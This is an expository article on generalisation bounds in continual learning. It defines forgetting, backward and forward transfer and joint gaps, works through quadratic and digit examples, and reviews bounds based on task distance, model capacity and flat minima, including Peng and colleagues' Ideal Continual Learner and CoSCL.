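# Generalisation bounds for continual learning: how forgetting and transfer enter the risk

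## Risk, forgetting and transfer over a sequence of tasks

In continual learning, one model learns a sequence of tasks, usually with little or no access to data from the earlier ones. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the example of a pedestrian detector for a car that has to work in several countries. Engineers train the detector in one country until it performs well, then ship the car to the next and continue training. By the end, the detector may perform badly in the first country, a loss that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies mostly avoid this by retraining the whole network on old and new data together, which takes a lot of computation, according to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*. Theorists want a guaranteed upper limit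 on the error that a model trained without this step makes on new data from every task it has been trained on.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition facts that involve a one, then those that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network no longer got the ones right. This forgetting is called "catastrophic" because people forget far less. The result contradicted a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small parameter changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990, and researchers found the same weakness in modern deep networks in 2013.

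### The set-up

Suppose a learner trains on $T$ tasks in sequence. Task $i$ consists of a probability distribution $D_i$ over examples (typically an input with its correct label) and a loss $f(w;z)$, which is higher the worse a model with parameters $w$ does on example $z$. For each task, the learner receives a training set $S_i$ of $n$ independent draws from $D_i$. It starts at $w_0$, trains on $S_1$ to reach $w_1$, then trains from $w_1$ on $S_2$ to reach $w_2$, and so on up to $w_T$. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, with training sets of equal size to keep the formulas simple.

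The difficulty of the problem depends on what the learner may keep. In the strictest version, it keeps only the current model. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, let it keep a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, but training on the second task still has access to the first only through that distribution. Less strict versions let the learner store some old examples. In replay, the learner trains on these together with the current task's data. It can also use them to check updates, as in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), where an update should not raise the loss on the stored examples.

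What the model must learn also depends on whether it is told, at test time, which task an input comes from. A standard benchmark splits the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). If the task's identity comes with the image, the model only has to choose between two digits, and the designer can give each task its own output layer or even its own network. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that separate networks forget nothing, so the challenge is to do better than that by sharing between tasks. Without the identity, one function must handle every task. The possible answers may stay the same while the inputs change, as when the model classifies each digit as even or odd, or the model may have to choose among all ten digits and so work out the task as well. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), which introduced this division, ranks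 the last case as the hardest. The definitions below cover all three cases, since the input inside $z$ may or may not include a task label.

### Risk, and the simplest bound on it

The population risk of a model on task $i$ is its expected loss on fresh data from that task. The empirical risk is its average loss on the task's training set:

$$R_i(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_i}\,f(w;z),\qquad \hat R_i(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(w;z_{i,k}).$$

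"Risk" without an adjective means population risk. The generalisation gap is $R_i(w)-\hat R_i(w)$, which is positive when the model does worse on fresh data than on the training set. The excess risk is $R_i(w)-\min_{w'}R_i(w')$, where the minimum is over all models available to the learner. The single-task solution for task $i$ is the model that attains this minimum. The joint solution minimises the average of $R_1,\dots,R_T$, and its joint gap on a task is the amount by which its risk exceeds that of the single-task solution. If a single model is optimal for every task, it is called a shared minimiser, and every joint gap is zero.

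Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because $D_i$ is unknown. A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits the risk in terms of quantities one can compute or is willing to assume, and that fails only with small probability. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the simplest one, for a single task, a class of $M$ models and a loss between 0 and $C$. Fix one model before looking at the data. Its $n$ losses are then independent numbers with mean $R(w)$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average falls short of the mean by more than $s$:

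$$P\big(R(w)-\hat R(w)>s\big)\le e^{-2ns^2/C^2}.$$

This does not yet cover a trained model, because training picks the model with the data in view and tends to favour one that was lucky with the sample. The remedy is to add up the failure probabilities of all $M$ models, set the total equal to a tolerated level $\delta$ and solve for $s$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class then satisfies

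$$R(w)\le \hat R(w)+C\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 models, 10,000 samples, $\delta=0.05$ and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the square root is 0.022. A model that errs on 5% of its training set therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate of at most 7.2%. Four times the data would halve the margin. For neural networks, Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, counts every network that fits in 100 megabytes as a separate model. The corresponding bound on excess risk then needs about 28 billion samples to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that the network with the lowest training error is within 20 percentage points of the best one. The number is so large because this count treats near-identical networks as unrelated.

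The inequality holds for every model in the class, however the learner arrived at it, so it also applies to the final model $w_T$ on the first task, with the same margin. But the bound also includes the empirical risk $\hat R_1(w_T)$. In ordinary training the learner minimises the empirical risk and can compute it, whereas a continual learner has long since stopped minimising $\hat R_1$ and cannot compute it once the data of task 1 are gone. A useful bound therefore has to control this term in another way, such as by assuming that the tasks are close or limiting how far the model moves.

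### Forgetting, old-task risk and forward transfer

Forgetting on task $i$ is the risk after all training minus the risk just after the model learned that task. Averaged over the old tasks it is

$$F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_i(w_T)-R_i(w_i)\big).$$

Positive values are bad. A negative value means that later tasks improved the model on earlier ones. Theorists often take the expectation of $F_T$ over the random training sets and the randomness of the algorithm, as Zheng and colleagues do. The old-task risk keeps only the first half of the difference:

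$$B_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}R_i(w_T).$$

Friedman and Meir call $B_T$ the backward transfer loss and treat it as the quantity to reduce in practice. When a new task arrives, $R_i(w_i)$ is already fixed for every old task, so the learner can reduce forgetting only by reducing $B_T$.

Forward transfer measures help in the other direction, from old tasks to new. Let $v_i$ be the model that the learner would get from scratch, by training on $S_i$ alone from a fresh start. Then

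$$\mathrm{FWT}_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\big(R_i(v_i)-R_i(w_i)\big),$$

and here positive values are good. Apart from using accuracies in place of risks, this is the definition in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) and in the survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*.

A table with one row for each stage of training and one column for each task shows all of this. The error rates here are invented.

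| Model | Risk on task 1 | Risk on task 2 | Risk on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 ($w_1$) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After task 2 ($w_2$) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| After task 3 ($w_3$) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The diagonal gives the risk on each task just after it is learned, and the bottom row gives the final risks. Forgetting is $0.30-0.10=0.20$ on task 1 and $0.20-0.12=0.08$ on task 2, so average forgetting is $F_3=0.14$. The old-task risk is $(0.30+0.20)/2=0.25$. Calculating forward transfer also requires the risks from learning tasks 2 and 3 from scratch, which are not in the table. If these are 0.15 and 0.14, forward transfer is $(0.03+0.06)/2=0.045$.

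Papers sometimes use these names for different quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who introduced the table in terms of test accuracy, define backward transfer with the opposite sign to $F_T$. Their forward transfer compares accuracy on a task just before the model trains on it with accuracy at random initialisation. If the untrained model errs half the time, their forward transfer here is $(0.05+0.10)/2=0.075$. This calculation uses entries above the diagonal, which the definition of $\mathrm{FWT}_T$ ignores. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the model's best previous accuracy on a task. In their example, accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four tasks, so forgetting is 0.3, compared with 0.2 under the usual definition.

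### Little forgetting can mean little learning

Suppose all nine entries of the table were 0.50, the error rate of a model that guesses between two answers and never learns. Forgetting would be zero, because the error on each task never rises, but the old-task risk would be 0.50.

Real experiments show milder versions of this. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks of handwritten digits, each with its own rotation of the images. Twenty small networks, one per task, forgot nothing but reached an average accuracy of only 0.56 after one pass through the data. Their method, which keeps a memory of old examples, reached 0.86. A single network trained on the tasks in order, with no protection against forgetting, ended at 0.53 after one pass per task and at 0.43 after five, while its forgetting rose from 0.08 to 0.40. These figures imply that its average accuracy just after learning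 a task rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so roughly two thirds of the extra forgetting came from having learned more.

A theorem can also show low forgetting for a model that has learned little. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study linear regression with more parameters than training samples (the overparameterised regime). With the number of samples fixed, their formula for expected forgetting goes to zero as the number of parameters grows, which they count as a benefit of large models. But in the same limit, their formula for the average error over all tasks tends to the error of the all-zero model from which training began, because each training set moves such a large model only a tiny part of the way towards the true parameters. A bound on $F_T$ therefore guarantees very little without a bound on the risk just after learning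 each task.

### Training data or fresh data

Some papers compute forgetting on the old training sets, with $\hat R_i$ in place of $R_i$. Evron and colleagues define it as the average training loss over the tasks seen so far. Their linear models are overparameterised and fit each task exactly, so the loss on a task is zero just after learning and any later loss is forgetting. This measure is never negative, and Lin and colleagues object that it therefore cannot show when a later task helps an earlier one. Friedman and Meir are concerned about memorisation, because a learner could reproduce the right answer for every old training example and still fail on new examples from the same task.

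Forgetting measured by population risk equals forgetting on the training data plus the change in the generalisation gap on the old tasks. Zheng and colleagues bound the two terms separately.

### Three learners to compare

How good a sequential learner is depends on the baseline it is compared with. Learning from scratch trains a separate model $v_i$ for each task on $n$ samples. It involves no forgetting or transfer, but it requires storing $T$ models and knowing at test time which one to use. Joint training fits one model to all $Tn$ samples. It needs all the data at once, and it only approximates the joint solution defined above because the samples are finite. The sequential learner ends with the single model $w_T$ and may have kept nothing else.

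Joint training is the usual way to check whether a network is too small for all the tasks. On the rotated digits, the network that scored 0.53 when the tasks came in order scored 0.83 when Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shuffled the same data together, so its capacity was evidently not the obstacle. Joint training is not an upper limit on performance when the training budget is short, since their method with a memory did slightly better after one pass and matched it after five.

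The comparison with learning from scratch comes down to a line of algebra. For any task,

$$R_i(w_T)-R_i(v_i)=\underbrace{\big(R_i(w_T)-R_i(w_i)\big)}_{\text{forgetting}}-\underbrace{\big(R_i(v_i)-R_i(w_i)\big)}_{\text{forward transfer}}.$$

The final model is no worse on task $i$ than a model trained on that task alone exactly when the gain from earlier tasks is at least as large as the loss from later ones. In the table, task 2 gained 0.03 and lost 0.08, so the final model is 0.05 worse on it than a model trained on task 2 alone. Task 3 gained 0.06 and lost nothing because it came last. Task 1 has no earlier tasks to gain from, so the final model can beat a model trained on task 1 alone only if forgetting on task 1 is negative, meaning that later training lowered its risk.

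## The gap between the best single-task and the best joint solution

Learning from scratch gets better with more data. As the training set for task $k$ grows, a model trained on it alone can approach the single-task solution. A continual learner has to cover all $T$ tasks with one model, and there may be no model that is best at all of them. Write $w_k^*$ for the single-task solution of task $k$ and $w_J$ for the joint solution. Adding and subtracting $R_k(w_J)$ splits the excess risk of the final model into two parts:

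$$R_k(w_T)-R_k(w_k^*)=\big(R_k(w_T)-R_k(w_J)\big)+\underbrace{\big(R_k(w_J)-R_k(w_k^*)\big)}_{\text{joint gap}}.$$

The joint gap is never negative. It depends only on the tasks and the class of models, so more data or a better training algorithm cannot reduce it. The rest of the excess risk is the final model's risk minus the risk of the joint solution $w_J$. This difference can be negative on one task, because the final model may do better there and worse on others. Averaged over all tasks, it is at least zero, since no model has a lower average risk than $w_J$. The average excess risk of any single model is therefore at least the average joint gap.

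The joint gaps also set a minimum for forgetting. If the learner reaches the single-task solution of every task as it arrives, forgetting on each old task equals its final excess risk. The last task has no excess risk, so total forgetting $(T-1)F_T$ is at least the sum of the joint gaps. Forgetting can fall below that minimum only if the learner learns some task less well when it arrives.

### Two quadratic losses

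Take a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two tasks with risks

$$R_1(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad R_2(\theta)=\tfrac32(\theta-2)^2.$$

The single-task solutions are 0 and 2, each with zero risk on its own task. The joint solution is $\theta=1.5$, where the slopes $\theta$ and $3(\theta-2)$ cancel. Its risks, 1.125 on task 1 and 0.375 on task 2, are the joint gaps.

A learner that trains on task 1 and then on task 2 until convergence ends at $\theta=2$, with a risk of 2 on task 1. The joint gap accounts for 1.125 of this risk, and the remaining 0.875 is avoidable. Moving back from $\theta=2$ to $\theta=1.5$ removes the avoidable part but adds 0.375 to the risk on task 2, so the total risk over both tasks falls by 0.5.

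| Final model | Excess risk on task 1 | Excess risk on task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0$ (best for task 1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $\theta=1.5$ (joint solution) | 1.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| $\theta=2$ (best for task 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In general, let the two risks have curvatures (second derivatives) $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let their minima lie a distance $d$ apart. The joint solution is then $h_2d/(h_1+h_2)$ away from the first minimum and $h_1d/(h_1+h_2)$ away from the second. Substituting these distances gives the two joint gaps, which add up to

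$$\frac{h_1h_2^2d^2}{2(h_1+h_2)^2}+\frac{h_1^2h_2d^2}{2(h_1+h_2)^2}=\frac{h_1h_2\,d^2}{2(h_1+h_2)}.$$

The total gap grows with the square of the distance $d$, but it never exceeds $hd^2/2$, where $h$ is the smaller curvature. Two tasks with distant solutions therefore conflict very little if one task is nearly flat. The flatter task has the larger gap, here three quarters of the total. An average can hide this uneven split, so *Model Zoo* (2021) treats low risk on every task as a stronger requirement than low average risk.

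With many parameters, the curvatures become matrices. If the two matrices have the same axes, the formula applies along each axis separately and the contributions add up. If either task is flat along an axis, that axis contributes nothing.

For quadratic losses, *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) derives an update that takes a sequential learner to the joint solution of the training losses after every task. The learner stores only its current parameters and the average curvature of the tasks so far. In the example, with training sets of equal size, it has $\theta=0$ and a curvature of 1 after the first task. The second task has a curvature of 3 and its minimum at 2, so the average curvature becomes 2. The step $\Delta$ solves $2\Delta=\tfrac12\cdot3\cdot(2-0)$, so $\Delta=1.5$, which takes the learner to the joint solution. With $d$ parameters, the stored curvature is a $d\times d$ matrix.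 Its size does not grow with the number of tasks, but for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries.

### When the gap is zero

All joint gaps are zero exactly when the tasks have a shared minimiser. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) make this their basic assumption in *The Ideal Continual Learner*. According to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data*, earlier theory mostly assumes it too, by studying linear regression tasks whose labels all come from one true parameter vector. They also study tasks whose true parameters differ but average out to a common value, and they call learning without forgetting infeasible in that setting. In both papers, "without forgetting" means being optimal on every task at once, which is a much stronger condition than $F_T=0$.

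A shared minimiser is plausible when the right answer to a given input never changes. When a detector moves between countries, for example, a pedestrian is still labelled a pedestrian, so the tasks do not contradict each other. A small model may still have to trade accuracy in one country for accuracy in another because it cannot represent a rule that works in both, but extra capacity removes this part of the gap.

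To see what remains, suppose the loss is squared error and the class contains every function. Let $f_i(x)$ be the best prediction for input $x$ on task $i$. Mix the tasks in equal parts, and let $\pi_i(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ from the mixture belongs to task $i$. The joint solution predicts the weighted average $f_J(x)=\sum_i\pi_i(x)f_i(x)$, and the average joint gap is

$$\mathbb E_x\sum_{i=1}^{T}\pi_i(x)\big(f_i(x)-f_J(x)\big)^2.$$

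The gap is zero if, for every input, either it identifies the task or the same prediction is best on every task where it occurs. Otherwise, the gap stays above zero however large the model is.

Suppose task 1 is to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd and task 2 is to decide whether it is 5 or more, and a network must give one yes-or-no answer without being told which task applies. The correct answers agree for six digits and conflict for 1, 3, 6 and 8, so if all digits are equally common, the error rates on the two tasks add up to at least 0.4, however large the network is. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) use the same two tasks in an experiment, but add heavy noise to the images of the second task. A large enough network could then recognise the task from the noise and answer correctly on both.

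The gap can be smaller for the training losses than for the population risks. An overparameterised network can memorise the answers to both questions as long as no image occurs in both training sets. The two training losses then share a minimiser, even though the error rates on fresh images add up to at least 0.4. Conversely, noisy labels can push the minima of the training losses apart even when the risks share a minimiser. Peng and colleagues therefore state the assumption once for training losses and once for population risks, and point out that neither version implies the other.

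Extra parameters do not guarantee a zero gap in linear models either. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) derive the gap when each task's inputs span only some directions in parameter space. Tasks that use separate directions do not interfere with each other, but the gap remains where tasks share a direction and need different parameters along it.

A separate output layer for each task removes the direct conflict between answers. In the quadratic example, this is equivalent to storing both 0 and 2 and using whichever fits the task. In a network, the layers below are still shared, so the gap is zero only if they provide good enough features for every task. The model also needs the task's identity as an input at test time. That is realistic for a car, whose navigation system can supply the country, but not for a model that has to choose among all ten digits.

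Sometimes a much smaller task-specific part is enough, though not when the tasks are unrelated. *Model Zoo* analyses tasks whose inputs are transformations of one another, so a model for one task works on another once the inputs are transformed. For rotated digits, the learner could turn each image upright, use the same classifier for every task, and store only an angle for each.

### The Ideal Continual Learner

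Ordinary sequential training can miss a minimiser that the tasks share. For example, in a linear regression with two parameters, suppose every input is $(1,1)$ in task 1 and $(1,0)$ in task 2, and the correct output is always 2. The parameters $(2,0)$ solve both tasks. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ reaches $(1,1)$ on the first task and then $(2,1)$ on the second, where the model predicts 3 on task 1 instead of 2. All of this error is avoidable because the joint gap is zero for both tasks.

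The Ideal Continual Learner of Peng and colleagues avoids it by keeping every solution instead of one. It starts with the set $\mathcal K_0$ of all models in the class. At task $t$, it minimises the new training loss $L_t$ over the models it still has and keeps all the minimisers:

$$\mathcal K_t=\arg\min_{w\in\mathcal K_{t-1}}L_t(w).$$

In the example, the learner keeps the whole line $w_1+w_2=2$ after task 1. On task 2 it moves along this line to $(2,0)$.

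A short induction proves that the Ideal Continual Learner never forgets when all tasks share a minimiser. Suppose $\mathcal K_{t-1}$ contains exactly the models that are optimal for tasks 1 to $t-1$. By assumption, at least one of them is also optimal for task $t$. The minimum of $L_t$ within $\mathcal K_{t-1}$ then equals its minimum over all models, so the models in $\mathcal K_{t-1}$ that attain it are exactly those optimal for all $t$ tasks. Peng and colleagues extend the guarantee to fresh data, with an error term that shrinks as the sample size grows, and derive a similar result for replay.

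The learner has to keep the whole set of minimisers, because any model it discards might be the only one that also suits a later task. For linear regression, one solution and a list of the directions in which it can still move are enough to describe the set. Peng and colleagues show that orthogonal gradient descent, which restricts each update to directions that leave the old outputs unchanged, converges to a solution in the same set. They call the learner "ideal" because nobody can compute the set of all minimisers for a deep network.

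When the tasks share a minimiser, the Ideal Continual Learner finds exactly the same models as joint training for any positive task weights, because a model that minimises every loss also minimises every weighted sum of them. Without a shared minimiser, the joint solution depends on the weights. In the quadratic example, giving task 1 three times the weight of task 2 moves the joint solution from 1.5 to 1 and changes the gaps to 0.5 and 1.5. Every $\theta$ between 0 and 2 is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model does better on one task without doing worse on the other. Nair and colleagues weight tasks by their number of samples, which is equivalent to pooling the data, so tasks with more samples have more influence on the solution.

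The Ideal Continual Learner does badly in this example. After task 1 its set contains only $\theta=0$, so it must stay there on task 2, where its excess risk is 6. It forgets nothing, but its total excess risk is three times that of ordinary sequential training. Peng and colleagues describe the same failure for regression tasks whose solution sets are parallel and do not meet, and warn that methods that approximate their learner, including orthogonal gradient descent, fail in the same way.

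They also define a relaxed version that lets each old training loss rise slightly above its minimum. They assume that the population risks still share a minimiser, so the allowance only has to cover sampling error. It would have to be larger for tasks with no shared minimiser. In the example, the learner reaches the joint solution only if it lets the loss on task 1 rise by 1.125, which equals the joint gap. The learner cannot compute this number before it has seen task 2.

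### Whether the joint solution is the right target

Many researchers treat joint training as the best result a continual learner could achieve. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that a joint learner sees all the datasets at once and so has strictly more information than any continual learner. The analysis covers only problems that joint learning can solve efficiently. In its model of two linear regression tasks, the joint learner's excess risk is the noise variance times the number of directions that the inputs span, divided by the sample size $n$. If the number of directions is fixed, this risk goes to zero as $n$ grows, so there is no joint gap.

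A learner with all the data could train a separate model for each task, so joint training is not necessarily the best use of that data. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a continual method has matched joint training on text and image classification, and concludes that learning new classes in sequence is ready for real applications. Matching joint training makes the first part of the excess-risk identity small on average. A large gap between the best joint and single-task solutions would not affect this comparison, because both methods would have it.

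A learner that forgets nothing can still do worse than joint training. Hess and colleagues split image datasets at random into four chunks, so that all four tasks had the same distribution and every joint gap was zero. They trained a network on the chunks in order and saved a copy of its feature extractor after each one. They then trained a linear classifier on the features from all the copies together, so that nothing the network had learned along the way was lost. A network trained at each stage on all the data seen so far was still more accurate, whether or not the features were learned with labels. Hess and colleagues attribute this to some useful features emerging only when a network sees the data together. Part of the advantage may also come from fitting one model to more samples. They leave open whether the same result holds for models with billions of parameters.

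Joint training may also fall short of what the user wants. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating driving planners, compared training on seven groups of data in sequence with joint training on all of them shuffled together. The joint runs scored higher in all four comparisons on a driving test where the planner's own moves affect what happens next, but none beat the model the updates started from. For one planner, joint training reduced the error on recorded drives without improving the driving score. The benchmark treats joint runs as reference points rather than upper bounds, both because of these results and because the joint runs differ from the sequential ones in training schedule and number of updates.

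Lanzillota and colleagues object to the target itself. They score a learner on the task it currently faces, averaged over its lifetime, so old tasks count only if they help with new ones. By that measure, minimising the average loss over all past tasks makes sense if future tasks will resemble past ones. When tasks keep changing in one direction, the joint solution falls further and further behind. Suppose every task has curvature $h$ and the single-task solution moves by $v$ each time. The joint solution for the first $k$ tasks is the mean of their solutions, which lies $(k-1)v/2$ behind the newest, so the joint gap on the newest task is

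$$\frac{h\,v^2(k-1)^2}{8}.$$

With $h=v=1$, the gap is 12.5 at the 11th task and 1,250 at the 101st. If the solutions follow a random walk instead, the expected gap grows in proportion to $k$, and it stays bounded if they remain within a fixed region. In experiments, joint training did worse than starting afresh on five unrelated image datasets, but much better than starting afresh on photographs that changed gradually over the years.

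The two sides agree when the tasks share a minimiser. Peng and colleagues prove that joint training is then optimal for every task, and Lanzillota and colleagues find that it has no lasting disadvantage on the current one. When tasks conflict, the choice depends on whether the old ones still matter. A car that will return to the first country needs a detector that works there, and Lanzillota and colleagues accept joint training as the standard where memory matters more than current performance. In other cases the old data should lose their influence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of outdated knowledge that interferes with new learning and users who ask for their data to be removed from a trained model.

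## Bounds from task distance and model capacity

A learner that no longer has the data from its old tasks can still measure its error on the current one. The oldest bounds for continual learning add two margins to this error, one for the limited number of samples and one for the difference between the tasks. The sampling margin depends on the capacity of the model class, which is roughly how varied its models' predictions can be. Researchers first combined the two margins for domain adaptation, where a model trained on data from one source has to work on data from another. Most of the papers below build on a version of this bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010.

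### Capacity

The simplest bound has a margin that grows with $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of models, so it fails for an infinite class. But if every answer is yes or no, $n$ examples allow at most $2^n$ patterns of answers, and many classes produce far fewer. The VC dimension $D$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern. A rule that answers yes above some threshold on a line has VC dimension 1, because it cannot answer yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. Beyond $D$ examples, the number of patterns grows only as a power of $n$, and $D\log(n/D)$ takes the place of $\log M$. Up to constants, every model in the class then satisfies

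$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{D\log(n/D)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Rademacher complexity takes the actual data distribution into account. It attaches a random sign $\sigma_k=\pm1$ to each example and asks how closely the losses of some model in the class can follow these signs:

$$\mathfrak R_n=\mathbb E\,\sup_w\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\sigma_k f(w;z_k).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class has a generalisation gap of at most $2\mathfrak R_n+C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$, for losses between 0 and $C$. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ is near zero for a class that cannot fit random noise.

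### From the current task to an old one

Suppose again that all answers are yes or no, with a loss of 1 for a wrong one. Write $R_i(w,u)$ for the probability that models $w$ and $u$ disagree on an input from task $i$. The learner has just trained $w$ on task 2 and wants to limit its risk on task 1. Take any other model $u$ as a reference. Wherever $w$ is wrong, either $u$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

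$$R_1(w)\le R_1(u)+R_1(w,u).$$

The learner cannot measure the disagreement on task 1, but it can limit the difference from the disagreement on task 2. Let $d(1,2)$ be the largest value of $|R_1(w,w')-R_2(w,w')|$ over all pairs of models in the class. Then $R_1(w,u)\le R_2(w,u)+d(1,2)$. Two models can disagree on task 2 only where at least one of them is wrong, so $R_2(w,u)\le R_2(w)+R_2(u)$. Combining the three inequalities and choosing the best reference gives

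$$R_1(w)\le R_2(w)+d(1,2)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_u\big(R_1(u)+R_2(u)\big).$$

The best reference is the joint solution of the two tasks, so $\lambda$ is the sum of the two lowest single-task risks and the two joint gaps. The earlier pair of digit questions (odd or even, and 5 or more) uses the same images, so $d=0$. If the class is rich enough, $\lambda$ is 0.4. A model that answers the second question perfectly has a risk of 0.4 on the first, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

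The distance $d$ does not involve labels. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell which task an input came from. If the best such classifier has an average error rate of $\epsilon$, then $d=1-2\epsilon$, so the distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 0.8 if it errs 10% of the time. Many papers use the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence, which is $2d$. The term $\lambda$ is harder to estimate because it requires labelled data from both tasks.

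*MoASE++* (2026) uses an older version of the inequality to justify a method for adapting a model to changing data while it is in use. This version uses the total variation distance in place of $d$, and a measure of how often the correct answers differ in place of $\lambda$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is never smaller than $d$, because it covers every event, not just disagreements between two models. It is close to 1 between upright digits and digits turned by 90 degrees, because almost no image occurs in both sets, so the bound guarantees nothing in that case. The distance $d$ has the same weakness when the model class is very rich. A larger class can reduce $\lambda$, but it can only increase $d$ and the capacity margin.

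### Many old tasks

Averaging the inequality over all old tasks bounds the old-task risk:

$$B_T\le R_T(w_T)+\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(d(i,T)+\lambda_i\big),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the error of the best common model for tasks $i$ and $T$. One could instead treat the old tasks as a single mixture. The distance from the mixture to the new task is never larger than the average distance, but one reference model must then suit all the tasks at once, so $\lambda$ may grow.

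The inequality holds for every model in the class. A model trained from scratch on task $T$ alone gets the same guarantee as a continual learner with the same risk on that task, so the bound cannot show that a learner has remembered anything from the old tasks.

Taking the previous model $w_{T-1}$ as the reference, instead of the best common model, avoids this problem. The first two steps of the derivation then give

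$$R_i(w_T)-R_i(w_{T-1})\le R_T(w_T,w_{T-1})+d(i,T).$$

The left side is the forgetting that the latest task causes, and the learner can measure the disagreement on the right using only current inputs. *Exploring Open-world Continual Learning with Knowns-Unknowns Knowledge Transfer* (2025) has a bound of this kind, which gives each old task three weights that sum to one, for the error on its old samples, the disagreement between the current and previous models, and the distance to the new task. A method can then put less weight on the distance when tasks are far apart. Without old samples, the distances add up over a long sequence. If an old task is at a distance of 0.2 from each of five later tasks, those distances alone raise the bound on its forgetting to 1, which is already the largest possible value.

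### Flat minima and several small learners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CoSCL*, add the shape of the loss around the solution. They define a robust empirical risk $\hat R^b(w)$ as the highest empirical risk that any parameter change of length up to $b$ can produce. It stays close to the ordinary empirical risk if the minimum is flat. Their bound on the old-task risk is

$$B_T\le\hat R^b_T(w_T)+\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}d(i,T)+\sqrt{\frac{D\ln(n/D)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

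A corresponding bound on the new task's risk uses the robust empirical risk on the old tasks and the total number of old samples. Wang and colleagues conclude from these two bounds that learning new tasks and remembering old ones do not have to conflict, because flatter minima, closer tasks and lower capacity would help both.

The bound has no $\lambda$ because the proof assumes that one labelling function holds for all tasks. This assumption is reasonable when each task introduces new classes of images. It fails for the two questions about digits, where a network that answers the second perfectly could have a bound near zero and a true risk of 0.4 on the first. The proof also gives little information about memory, because it bounds the old-task risk of a model trained only on the new task and then assumes that the continual learner does better.

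The bound also does not show that flatness lowers the risk. The proof first bounds the risk by the ordinary empirical risk plus the capacity margin, then replaces the empirical risk with the robust one, which is at least as large, so setting $b=0$ gives a tighter bound. *Incorporating neuro-inspired adaptability for continual learning in artificial intelligence* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, contains a version in which flatness does matter. Under some technical conditions, the capacity margin becomes an increasing function of $\|w\|^2/b^2$. A larger $b$ then reduces the margin but raises the robust risk, and a flat minimum keeps that rise small.

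*CoSCL* (2022) replaces one wide network with five narrow ones that all learn every task. Its justification is a bound for a union of $K$ model classes, each with a smaller VC dimension $D_i$ than the union's $D$. The bound on excess risk for a single class contains the capacity margin twice. In the bound for the union, one copy uses the largest $D_i$ instead of $D$, but there is an additional small term in $\ln K$. The other copy still uses $D$, so the improvement can never exceed a factor of two. The theorem also covers only choosing a model from one of the classes, whereas the method combines the features of all five networks.

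In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, small networks outperformed a single larger one only when their features were combined. The experiment split the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset into 20 tasks by category and used an existing method that penalises changes to parameters important for old tasks. A single network with 837,000 parameters reached an average accuracy of 51.7%. Averaging the predictions of five small, independently trained networks gave only 43.9%. Combining their features raised accuracy to 57.7%, and adding task-specific gates and a penalty on disagreement raised it to 60.8%, with slightly fewer parameters than the single network. Low capacity alone cannot explain the gain, since the independently trained networks were small too.

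The group also measured the two quantities in the bound. The combined network had a flatter loss, and a classifier was less accurate at telling the tasks apart from that network's features. A learner can change the distance between the tasks' features, although the distance between their images is fixed. Adding model classes to the union cannot explain the smaller distance, because enlarging the set of classifiers never makes the tasks harder to tell apart.

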